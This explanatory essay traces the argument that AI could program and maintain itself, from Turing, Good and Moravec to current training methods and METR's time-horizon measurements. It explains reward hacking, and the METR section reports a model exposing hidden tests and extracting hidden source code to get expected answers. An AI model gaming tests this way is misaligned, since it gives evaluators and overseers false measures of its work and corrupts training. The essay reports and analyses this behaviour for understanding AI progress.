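# AI Taking Over the Programming and Maintenance of Machines, and How Fast That Could Change the World

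## The argument that machines could program and maintain themselves

People program machines and keep them running. Programming an artificial intelligence (AI) system means writing its software, choosing what it learns from and working out how to make the next version better. Keeping it running means building the hardware, supplying electricity and replacing parts that fail. An argument almost as old as the electronic computer holds that machines could take over both kinds of work, and that their improvement would then be limited only by how fast machines can work, rather than by the pace of human engineers.

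That is a large conclusion, and it rests on several separate claims, some far better supported than others. The writers who first proposed it did not all hold the same views.

### Turing's masters and servants

In February 1947 the British mathematician Alan Turing lectured to the London Mathematical Society on the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE), an electronic computer he had designed, which still existed mostly on paper. Jack Copeland, who edited the lecture's text for *The Essential Turing* (2004), calls it the earliest known public lecture to mention computer intelligence.

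In Turing's day, a program was called an "instruction table" and was entered on punched cards. Turing divided the people who would work with the ACE into masters and servants. The masters would write the instruction tables and think up new uses for the machine. The servants would feed it cards, collect the data it needed and repair any parts that failed. He predicted that, in time, "the calculator itself will take over the functions both of masters and of servants".

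Turing expected the servants and the masters to lose their jobs in different ways. Mechanical and electrical limbs and sense organs would replace the servants. For example, a device could follow a curve on paper and read off the values, a job that young women then did by eye before punching the numbers onto cards. The masters' work would be automated one technique at a time. Whenever some part of programming became routine, somebody could write an instruction table that let the computer do that part itself. Turing warned that the masters might refuse to give up their jobs and hide their work behind mystery and "well chosen gibberish" whenever anyone suggested automating it.

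Later in the lecture, Turing imagined a machine with instruction tables that could modify those same tables. After running for some time, it might still produce the results its makers wanted, but much more efficiently and in a way none of them had foreseen. Turing compared it to a pupil who had learnt much from a master and added much more. Such a machine would be improving its own software, but he did not claim that the improvement would be fast. He said one should not expect a machine to build up a great many instruction tables on its own, since no human adds very much to the body of knowledge either. He also thought the ACE would create work for good mathematicians, because somebody had to put problems into a form it could compute.

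### Good's intelligence explosion

The claim about speed came from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thought human survival depended on building one early, but acknowledged that its value to the world might be negative.

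Good's argument is only a few sentences long and depends mostly on its definition of the machine. He defined it as one that beats people at everything, but the explosion requires only that it beat them at designing machines. A system that was excellent at computer engineering and bad at poetry would be enough.

Good answered two objections. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no reason to build a machine with the intelligence of a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be a poor investment, but thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He offered no evidence for that figure, and his reply depends on it. If going past human ability cost a thousand times as much, Bowden's objection would have been reasonable. The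 other objection came from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor because it does not want to lose its job, much like Turing's masters. Good replied that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

Good said almost nothing about the servants' half of the work. His machine designs new machines, but he left open who would build and repair them.

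### Moravec's machines that look after themselves

Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher then at Stanford University, brought the two halves of the argument back together. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) made a more modest assumption than Good's, that machines would be only as clever as people. He argued that even these machines would have large advantages over human workers. They would cost far less to produce and keep, so the same money would put more of them to work. They would not tire, and their makers could specialise them for particular tasks. Most importantly, they could work as programmers and engineers on the software and hardware "which make them what they are". Each generation would then be smarter and cheaper than the one before. This version of the argument relies on the machines' numbers and low cost, whereas Good's relied on their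 superior intelligence.

Moravec also described how the loop might start long before machines reached human ability. With more processing power, researchers could compare methods by experiment instead of reasoning out the best one in advance. They could use compilers (programs that translate human-written code into machine instructions) that do more to make code efficient. Software for symbolic mathematics would speed up theoretical work. Each gain would improve the systems researchers were using to look for the next one. The early results would be clumsy, "inefficient kludges busily contributing to their own improvement", but he expected them to arrive sooner than anything designed from first principles.

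On the physical side, Moravec expected cheap robot labour to help push down the price of electronics, and he imagined machines turning lunar material into automatic factories in orbit. He took the idea further a decade later in *Mind Children*. Moravec (1988) argued that cultural evolution would eventually no longer need human beings, once machines knew enough to manage "their own maintenance, reproduction, and self-improvement without help". Reproduction here means building more machines, so the phrase covers the work of the factory as well as the jobs of Turing's masters and servants.

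Moravec himself noted a complication in *The Universal Robot* (1991). Reasoning had turned out to be much easier for machines than perceiving and acting. Carnegie Mellon University had produced two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level as long as somebody typed in the moves, but the best robot available for finding and moving the actual pieces was complicated and unreliable. If that pattern holds, programmers may lose their jobs well before the people who maintain the machines.

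### Models, compute and software progress

The people who build current AI systems do not have to write out every instruction, as Turing's masters did, and this changes what it means for a machine to program a machine. An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. An automatic process called training sets the weights by repeatedly running the model on examples or practice tasks, measuring how well it did, and adjusting the weights slightly towards better results. Similarly, Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a large artificial neural network and to learn through positive and negative reinforcement, rather as a child does.

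What a model learns in training is stored in its weights, which anyone who has them can copy like any other file. Each human engineer has to be educated separately, but a model trained once can be run as a thousand copies if there are enough computers.

Compute, the computing power used to train models, run them and test research ideas, is the scarce input. Agents do much of AI's programming. They are models that carry out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. An agent fixing a fault in a program reads the files, makes a change, runs the tests, looks at what went wrong and tries again. AI research here means all the work of making better AI systems, from choosing questions to writing code and running experiments.

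Developers can get more out of AI by buying more or better chips, or by improving the software. Software progress means using better algorithms, data and training methods to get more from a fixed amount of compute. If a new training method reaches the same result with half the compute, it helps a developer's next training run as much as doubling the number of chips would, without any new chips being made. The developer can also use it immediately on every suitable machine they already have.

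Moravec estimated that his computer vision programs from the 1970s would have needed 10 to 100 times as many computers if he had run them in interpreted Lisp, a convenient high-level language, instead of hand-written machine code. But efficient machine code took people much longer to write. Machines that could write programs with little human labour would remove much of that drawback, which is one way automated programming could get more out of the same hardware.

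### Five premises, and what would make them false

The current name for the loop is recursive self-improvement: AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. Turing, Good and Moravec never set the reasoning out step by step, but taken together their arguments come to something like this:

1. Machines can do the work of programming and maintaining machines.
2. Machines can do this work faster than people, or in greater numbers.
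3. The work improves the machines that do it.
4. The gains do not run out too soon.
5. The physical supports, such as chips, electricity, factories and repairs, keep up.

If all five hold, machines improve at a pace that people no longer set.

The argument that machines could program and maintain themselves does not require a theory of intelligence, although the philosopher David Chalmers used one when he recast Good's argument in *The Singularity* (2010). He argued that there will be human-level AI, then AI beyond the most intelligent human, and then AI as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. Critics can object that intelligence is not a single quantity measurable in people, mice and machines alike. This objection has less force against an argument about work, because people can check whether programs get written and servers get repaired without measuring intelligence.

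Machines could be very good at most of the work, and the premise would still be false if people had to keep some essential part of it. Eryk Salvaggio, a critic of the current enthusiasm, thinks this is the case today. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) credits much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics to training on tasks where software can check the answer automatically. Salvaggio argues that skill at those tasks does not show that models are advancing in the other ways that self-improvement requires. He grants that coding itself is checkable, so the doubt applies mainly to work such as choosing a research question or noticing that an approach has failed. People might also have to keep the physical work, for the reason Moravec gave.

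The share of a job that people still do limits how much machines can speed it up. If machines do nine-tenths of a job instantly and people do the remaining tenth at their old pace, the whole job goes ten times faster, and improving the machines cannot make it go any faster. A tenfold speedup would still be a remarkable change, but not an explosion. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad applies the same arithmetic to the parts of an algorithm and concludes that a single bottleneck is enough to slow growth.

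The claim about speed and numbers fails if machine labour is slow, or so expensive that people are still better value, which was Bowden's point. It could also fail because copies of one model share the same training and may all have the same ideas, unlike a thousand different engineers. Salvaggio compares such a closed system to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker, because without varied input the loop produces noise. How serious this is depends on how much variety developers can get from different instructions, different data and the results of real experiments, none of which come from the model alone.

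Next, the work has to feed back into improving AI. An agent that writes excellent software for an online shop does nothing to improve AI. Repair has a weaker link to improvement than programming does, since a robot that replaces a failed drive only restores what was there before. Maintenance keeps the machines running without human labour, and manufacturing adds to their number. Even when AI does work on AI, Salvaggio fairly asks what the "self" in self-improvement refers to. An AI coding agent usually improves the code, data and experiments that developers use to make its successor, while its own weights stay the same. The "self" that improves is therefore a chain of models, together with the company and computers that produce them. If any step in that process still depends on human judgement, the improvement is not fully automated.

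Thorstad mainly disputes the assumption that the gains will last. He argues that in most fields, good ideas get harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, after adjusting for inflation, and fewer than one in the 2000s. In semiconductors, research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad thinks the cause lies in the problems themselves, so having machines do the research would not remove it. He also warns against assuming that a trend will keep accelerating just because it has so far, as in a 1960 model that projected world population would become infinite by 2026.

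The semiconductor case can support either side. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years during that period because the industry kept adding people and money. Research that supplied its own growing workforce might sustain its progress in the same way, and whether that workforce would grow faster than the problems get harder is a mathematical question about feedback. The size of the gains required also matters. Thorstad argues against the prospect of machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and he accepts that declining productivity may not greatly threaten research that goes only slightly beyond current knowledge. The claim that AI could compress a decade of progress into two or three years requires a much weaker version of this premise than Good's argument did.

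Research also depends on physical supports, and a programme can have all the programmers it wants and still have to wait for its computers. When Moravec was teaching a robot vehicle to steer around obstacles by camera, his program needed several minutes for each image. He often needed tens of images to tell whether a change had helped, so one test could take hours. He could not reasonably try many of his more promising ideas, because they would have made the program another 10 or 100 times slower. A hundred extra programmers would have been little use to him without more compute. They would be similarly little use to a whole industry if chips, power stations or repair crews could not keep pace with the research.

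Moravec's answer was that machines would do the physical work as well. Another possibility is that software progress alone goes far enough, and the existing hardware only has to keep running. This would depend much less on robots and factories, but much more on the assumption that ideas for improving software will not run out.

### Whether, when and how fast

The argument combines three questions: whether machines will take over programming and maintaining machines, when they will do it, and how quickly things will change afterwards. People often treat it as a single prediction to accept or reject.

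Chalmers separates these by qualifying each step. Human-level AI arrives "before long", the later stages arrive "soon after", and all of it happens only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. It might be a disaster such as a nuclear war, a lack of desire to continue, or a deliberate decision to prevent such systems from being created. So whether this happens is partly a matter of choice. All five premises could be true of machines whose owners decide not to use them this way, and Turing's reluctant masters would count as defeaters if they succeeded.

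Estimating when machines might take over this work requires separate evidence, such as the price of hardware and the rate at which AI has been improving. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine before the year 2000, and Moravec thought hardware to match a human being might be about ten years away. Both were wrong about the date, which counts against their forecasts and the assumptions behind them, but not against the claim that machines able to do this work would go on to improve themselves. There may also be no single date to predict. If Turing was right that machines take over techniques one by one, they could take over coding, research and repair in different decades.

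The word "explosion" covers two ideas about the pace of change after machines take over their own programming and maintenance. In an intelligence explosion, each machine designs a more capable one, while in what Chalmers calls a speed explosion, the machines only get faster. Suppose designers who themselves run on processors need two years to double the speed of a processor. After the first doubling, they would do the next two years' work in one year, then in six months, then in three, though physical limits would eventually end the sequence. Either explosion could happen without the other, and machines could take over their own programming and maintenance without either. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may come close to human intelligence, but still rejects the growth that is supposed to follow.

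## How knowledge gets into machines and passes between them

A machine that takes over an engineer's job needs the engineer's knowledge. People can put knowledge into a machine by writing instructions, supplying examples, or setting practice tasks and scoring the results. Developers combine all three methods in current AI systems, and AI now does part of this work. Once one machine has the knowledge, others can get it far faster than a person could learn it.

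### Written instructions

Writing code is the oldest way to put knowledge into a machine. A programmer works out how to solve a problem and writes down every step the computer must follow. The result is exact, and anyone who reads the programming language can check it. However, the programmer has to understand the method well enough to spell it out, which is slow and sometimes impossible. Turing estimated in 1950 that sixty people writing code at his own speed, about a thousand digits a day, might need fifty years to write an intelligent program, if they threw nothing away. He preferred to program something like a child's mind and then educate it. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, estimated that this education would take less than 1% of the labour needed to program the adult mind directly.

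AI now writes much of the code at the companies that build it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code that went into its codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. When Anthropic's chief executive said in late 2025 that AI was writing 90% of the code on many of its teams, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put the average for the whole company closer to 50%.

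These percentages count lines of code, and a model can write a line using knowledge from the engineer who requested it. Anthropic's engineers still set the goals, but the company says they no longer need to supply the method.

### Examples

Training on examples lets people pass on skills they cannot spell out. A model trained on trillions of words picks up the rules of English grammar by learning to predict the text, so nobody has to state them. But nobody can read the trained model the way they can read code. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, said in an American television interview that people write the program that tells a network how to learn but have only a partial idea of what it has taken from the data. The Chinese news site 观察者网 (2026) translated the interview under the title *中国对AI的理解，比美国政府要深入得多*.

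People wrote most of this material for other reasons, so developers pay little to produce it. They do pay to collect and filter it, and for the compute to train on it. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, reports that the first stage of one model's training used 45 trillion tokens (pieces of text or images). Someone who read 300 words a minute, eight hours a day, for fifty years would get through fewer than three billion words.

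Ordinary text seldom records how a professional does a job from start to finish, so developers also buy examples. Mercor, which sells them, says in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat* that around 2024 the work of producing them began to move from low-skilled crowd workers to engineers, lawyers, doctors and bankers. Even an expert's example leaves things out. A finished contract, for instance, omits the clauses the lawyer considered and rejected, and the reasons for rejecting them.

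AI can now produce training examples as well. A developer can have a model attempt a task many times, keep the attempts that succeeded, and train on those. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, DeepSeek used a standard method for the later stages of training and made all its substantive changes to the data, building large automated systems to generate examples and practice environments.

### Graded practice

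In reinforcement learning, a model has to find its own way to do a job rather than learn one from examples, and training favours whatever approaches a grader scores well. Someone has to build the task, the simulated workplace and the grader. A simple setup consists of a copy of Excel with raw sales data, an instruction to make a table of revenue by region, and a program that compares the model's table with a correct one.

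Barber and Denain gathered answers from 18 people in this new industry for the research group Epoch AI. Tasks usually cost $200 to $2,000 each, but rare, complicated ones reached $20,000. A copy of a website for AI to practise on costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a product like Slack. Specialist start-ups, older data companies and AI developers all do this work. One founder said that knowing the field matters more than machine learning skills when writing tasks. Another said that finding experts is not that hard, but managing them and checking their work is.

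A task's difficulty also has to suit the model, because if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, training has no better attempt to reinforce. Interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and a developer might drop a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time.

A model learns from practice only what the grader measures. Many programs can pass the same tests, though some are much better designed than others. A model may also find a way to score well without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model asked to fix a fault in an old version of a program may look up a later version that already contains the fix. If the grader accepts this, training makes the model more likely to cheat again.

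In several 2026 projects, AI did most of the work of building tasks. For *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026), researchers at Tencent and Fudan University asked experts to outline what a job starts from, which decisions it involves and what it should produce. A teacher might describe testing a class on a unit, grouping the mistakes and explaining them. An AI agent then searched for suitable real files, and the system wrote tasks, hidden solution plans and graders based on facts it could check in those files. This produced 16,665 tasks in 40 professional fields.

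The Tencent and Fudan researchers trained a small open model on recorded attempts at these tasks, and its score on GDPval rose from 45.5 to 73.6. GDPval is a test of professional work that OpenAI wrote with experts averaging 14 years of experience, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*. The real files made the practice more lifelike. When the researchers had a language model invent the files instead, the workplaces contained less than a fifth as many files, and most of the useful information was in a few obvious places.

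Without such anchors, AI builds many practice tasks that don't work. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) examined AI-made web environments and found that only 48.6% of their tasks could be completed. Three rounds of automated repair raised the figure to 90.7%. The tasks can also be too easy. *AutoGym* (2026) points out that when a model writes tasks in a single pass, models of the same class can generally solve them, and that the answers depend on an AI's judgement of what is correct.

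Two papers describe ways around this ceiling. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system in which agents break working computer environments to produce errors for use in training. Breaking something is usually easier than repairing it, so the agent that sets the exercise need not be able to solve it. *SPADE* (2026) instead trains the AI that designs the environments alongside the AI that practises in them, so that the difficulty can rise as the learner improves.

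AI-made practice tasks can be very cheap. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) compared four ways of generating tasks for agents that work by typing commands, and each produced 100 checked environments using between 2.3 and 2.9 million tokens. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, each environment cost less than 30 cents, hundreds of times less than the cheapest tasks in Barber and Denain's range. The comparison somewhat overstates the savings, because these environments were variations on existing tasks.

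A low price for practice tasks may not matter much. Mechanize, which sells them, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 of compute training on each one, so a bad task can waste far more than its low price saved. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* predicts a move towards full-time experts who spend months on the work. The company has an obvious interest in that prediction, but the 2026 systems do still depend on people for outlines, starting tasks or real files, and for now AI mostly expands on what experts contribute.

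### From one machine to many

People pass on knowledge by talking, writing and demonstrating, and every learner has to rebuild it in their own head. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton (2023) argued that digital machines have a basic advantage here, because their weights can outlast any computer that runs them. In brains, and in possible analogue computers whose learning would depend on the quirks of one piece of hardware, the knowledge dies with the hardware. Hinton called this kind of computation mortal. A mortal computer could pass on its knowledge only by having a younger one imitate its outputs, which is slow.

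A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A network link that carries 100 gigabits a second can copy it to another machine in about 160 seconds, whereas training a new engineer takes years.

Real systems can be faster still. *Large-Scale Sharded Weight Transfer with Ray Direct Transport (RDT) in vLLM* (Hao, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) describes sending updated weights for Kimi K2, a Chinese model of about this size, from the computers training it to four running copies in 7.53 seconds, using many links at once. Less favourable setups take much longer. AI Engineer (2026), which runs a conference for developers, reports one speaker's estimate of minutes to hours for a 500-gigabyte file. Models are also growing. The newer Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to LMSYS (2026), and at two bytes each they would take about seven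 and a half minutes to send over the 100-gigabit link.

Copying can therefore spread a skill within minutes, but the comparison does not show that machines learn a hundred thousand times faster than people, because the 160 seconds cover only the copying of existing knowledge. The engineer's years of learning are more fairly compared with the training run, which takes trillions of tokens and the work of paid experts. Each copy also needs hardware. In the Kimi K2 test, every running copy occupied 32 Nvidia H100 chips, which are much harder to obtain than two minutes of network time.

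Copying a model creates no new knowledge, and if a faulty grader has given the model a bad habit, every copy will have it too. Once someone has noticed the habit and trained it away, the corrected model can be copied just as easily.

Identical copies can also learn together. Each works through different data, the training system averages the changes to their weights, and every copy receives the average. In the abstract for his 2025 *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* at the University of Bristol, Hinton said this makes such models "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information". But machines learn much less from each example than people do. A person can become a competent engineer after reading less than a ten-thousandth as much as the DeepSeek model trained on.

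Copying and averaging require models with the same design, but distillation does not. A developer runs one model, the teacher, on many questions and trains another, the student, to produce the same outputs. The student can train on the teacher's finished text, or on the probability the teacher gave to each possible next word. The probabilities carry more information because they also show which alternatives came close. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teacher's probabilities are used to correct them word by word, so the student learns from its own mistakes. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* lists on-policy distillation as a routine step in training.

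Distillation is the same kind of imitation that Hinton called slow and painful in mortal computers, though a digital teacher can answer questions on thousands of machines at once. As in human teaching, the student learns only what the teacher's answers reveal, and it also picks up the teacher's mistakes.

Agents can also leave each other notes. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety and shared their findings with other agents working in parallel. Notes take effect immediately, without any change to the weights, and people can read them. But they contain only what an agent has put into words, and reading them takes up some of the limited amount of text an agent can work with at once.

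### What nobody writes down

The main objection to all of this is that much of what experts know is never written down. The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur made this case for programming in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). He argued that the primary product of programming is a "theory" in the programmers' heads, and that the program's text is secondary. Programmers who have this theory can explain how the program relates to the part of the world it serves, why each part of the code is the way it is, and how best to change the program when somebody wants something new.

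Naur's best evidence concerned a compiler. One group had written it, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language on a different computer. The second group had the annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and the first group to consult. Yet in several major cases it proposed patches that ignored what the design already offered and would have ruined its simplicity. The first group spotted these cases instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the new compiler without the first group's help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made that structure useless.

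He also described a 200,000-line system for monitoring factories. The programmers who found its faults had worked on it full time for several years. They relied almost entirely on the annotated code and what they already knew, and could not think of any other documentation that would help them.

Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if computers keep running it, and that reviving the theory from documents alone is "strictly impossible". If he was right, an agent given only the code and the documents can change a program but cannot maintain it properly. Much of the physical work probably involves such tacit knowledge too, such as a technician's ability to tell from the sound of a fan that it will soon fail.

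To change a program well, a programmer has to see how the new demand resembles what the program already does. Naur's argument depends on his view that nobody could reduce such resemblances to rules, any more than the resemblance between two faces or two tunes. This is a good argument against passing on the knowledge as written instructions, but a much weaker one against training, because neural networks recognise faces very well and nobody wrote the rules for that either. Naur himself thought that new programmers acquire a theory by working under the guidance of people who have it, much as people learn a musical instrument, and graded practice is a crude version of this.

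Barn and Clark disagree with Naur about how much people can write down. They argue that a program may have several theories, and that it must be possible to state these theories independently of the program. If so, better documents could convey more than Naur thought.

Anthropic says that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years, and the company notes that people struggle to keep so much unfamiliar code in mind. Agents can therefore do useful maintenance without spending years working with the people who wrote the program. But this does not refute Naur, whose second group also produced a working compiler. The damage he described was to the design, and it built up over about a decade, which is much longer than agents have been maintaining large programs.

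People may be losing their understanding of their own programs. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks for no clear reason, and said, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

### Learning on the job

Naur's fault-finders understood their system because they had spent years with it. Current models learn very little this way because their weights normally stay fixed after release. An agent that spends a day discovering the quirks of a company's software starts the next day without that knowledge, unless it has kept notes. A new employee also makes mistakes in the first week, but is unlikely to repeat them in the third year. Researchers in continual learning are trying to give models this ability to learn from experience.

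Hall reviewed AI's first fifty years and found that systems that learned from experience could not learn outside a predefined area, while general systems "learned" only when somebody programmed them. Today's models are general and learned from data, but almost all of that learning happened before they were deployed.

One response is to give models more room for notes. The model in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* can work with a million tokens at once. Its main record of that text takes 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of what the previous version needed, so a million tokens takes less than a gigabyte. An agent with this much space can reread its earlier notes and a good deal of code before each task. Naur's factory system still wouldn't fit, since it would need two million tokens at ten tokens a line. And if programming is like playing an instrument, as Naur thought, notes will be of limited help,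 because people can't learn to play an instrument just by reading about it.

Developers can also feed experience back into training. SemiAnalysis reports that Cursor and Windsurf, which make AI coding tools, train their own models on selected data from their users. This is a kind of learning on the job, but the companies do it in batches, so users have to wait for the next version of the model to get the improvements.

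A speaker covered by AI Engineer hypothesizes that fewer than 1% of a model's weights, in the form that running models use, change from one version to the next during reinforcement learning. If so, a developer could send only the changes, which should make more frequent updates feasible.

Deciding what the model should learn is harder. Training on new material can damage skills the model already has, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Ordinary work rarely comes with a grader, and the effects of a bad design decision may take months to appear. Customers may also object if a model learns from their files and a competitor then uses it.

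If developers solve these problems, machines would be able to learn from experience as employees do, and they might also be able to share what they learn. Copies of one model could work in thousands of offices during the day, and if averaging worked on what they had learned, each copy could start the next morning with the experience of all the others.

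## Writing and maintaining software

Turing expected programmers, whom he called the machine's "masters", to write its instruction tables and think up new uses for it. Programmers today also spend much of their time working on code written years ago, and figures for how much code AI writes are of little use for understanding that part of the job.

### From request to repair

Suppose an online shop wants to let customers return part of an order. Somebody first has to decide the rules, such as whether the shop reclaims a discount if a customer bought three shirts to get it and sends one back. A programmer then writes the code and tests it, a colleague reviews it, and the team releases it and watches for errors. After that, somebody has to keep the feature working for years as tax rules, the payment company's systems and the rest of the shop's code change.

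Agents can write software and do much of the testing alone when the request is clear. They are less reliable at working out what somebody wants, so they might write code that runs correctly but applies the wrong refund policy. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested could solve, but it still occasionally misread nuanced instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on.

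Tests are less reliable when an agent can influence its own results. An agent that writes both the code and the tests can build the same misunderstanding into both, and some agents cheat. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's trial submissions included code that exposed the hidden tests. On another task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

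An agent can review a change and point out likely faults, but on important systems a person usually still approves it. Human review gets harder as the amount of code grows, since agents can write code much faster than anyone can read it carefully.

Companies had automated much of releasing and monitoring software before AI agents arrived. A script can install a new version on a few servers, compare its error rate with the old version's, and switch back if the new rate is higher. Agents can also read the error records and suggest a cause. But a mistake at this stage reaches customers immediately, which is a good reason to keep a person in charge of the riskier decisions.

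### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's best-known measure of how much software work agents can do alone is the time horizon, which rates tasks by how long people take to do them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method.

METR pays skilled people to attempt most of the tasks as quickly as they can. These people have about five years of relevant experience on average, and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. METR then runs an agent six times on each task. Software scores the results, and staff check suspicious runs for cheating, which normally counts as failure.

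Agents usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones. For each agent, METR fits a curve that gives the probability of success for a task of any length. The curve can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is exactly one half. The 80% time horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

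OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, according to the forum user tdko. Those two points imply that k is about 0.8. If the curve kept that shape, GPT-5 would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks that take a person about half a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects 99% horizons to grow at a similar rate to the others.

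The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, though people often mistake it for the length of time an agent can work unsupervised. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Their success also varies among tasks of similar length. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent with a two-hour horizon may therefore be dependable at some two-hour tasks and useless at others, rather than having an even chance at each.

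METR also tries to exclude tasks that are long only because they are repetitive. A thousand separate one-hour problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could divide them up. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

### From two seconds to a working week

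| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | about 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | late 2026 | about a working week |

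The longest time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, according to METR (2026), and has grown faster since. The Information reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, as cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The figure for GPT-6 Astra also comes from The Information's report.

The pace has surprised people who follow it closely. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called that forecast much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours.

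### Why the highest figures are unreliable

METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is 5.3 to 66 hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that the interval for the early version of Mythos Preview is 8.5 to 55 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it used for these models.

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks. If a model solves nearly every task, that length is at or beyond the longest tasks in the set, and the estimate depends on a handful of results. The lengths of those long tasks are also uncertain. The set used for these models had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them, and the other lengths were estimates.

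With so few long tasks, a model's measured horizon can depend more on how its attempts are scored than on how well it performs. METR's standard method, which counts cheating as failure, gave GPT-5.6 Sol a horizon of about 11 hours. Counting the attempts that involved cheating as successes raised it to more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust, and relied on other benchmarks and the longer trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

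The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would lengthen or shorten the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Such an error affects old and new models alike, so it has little effect on the trend. It would distort the trend if METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

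A steady doubling time also need not mean steady progress. The statistician William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for them. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases, and some of the earlier growth reflected only small gains in ability. Outside that range, the relationship between task length and difficulty is close to a straight line, so this finding does not explain away the growth since 2025.

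METR replaced its task set in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new set includes much longer tasks, which provide more data for the top of the curve. But most of the human completion times are now estimates, because paying several experts to spend weeks on each task would be slow and very expensive.

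### What the tasks leave out

METR's tasks cover the middle of the refund example. Somebody has already decided what is needed, the instructions are clear, and software can score the result. Nobody has to maintain the code afterwards. The people whose times METR used were also new to each task, so METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire. Somebody who already knew the project would often be quicker.

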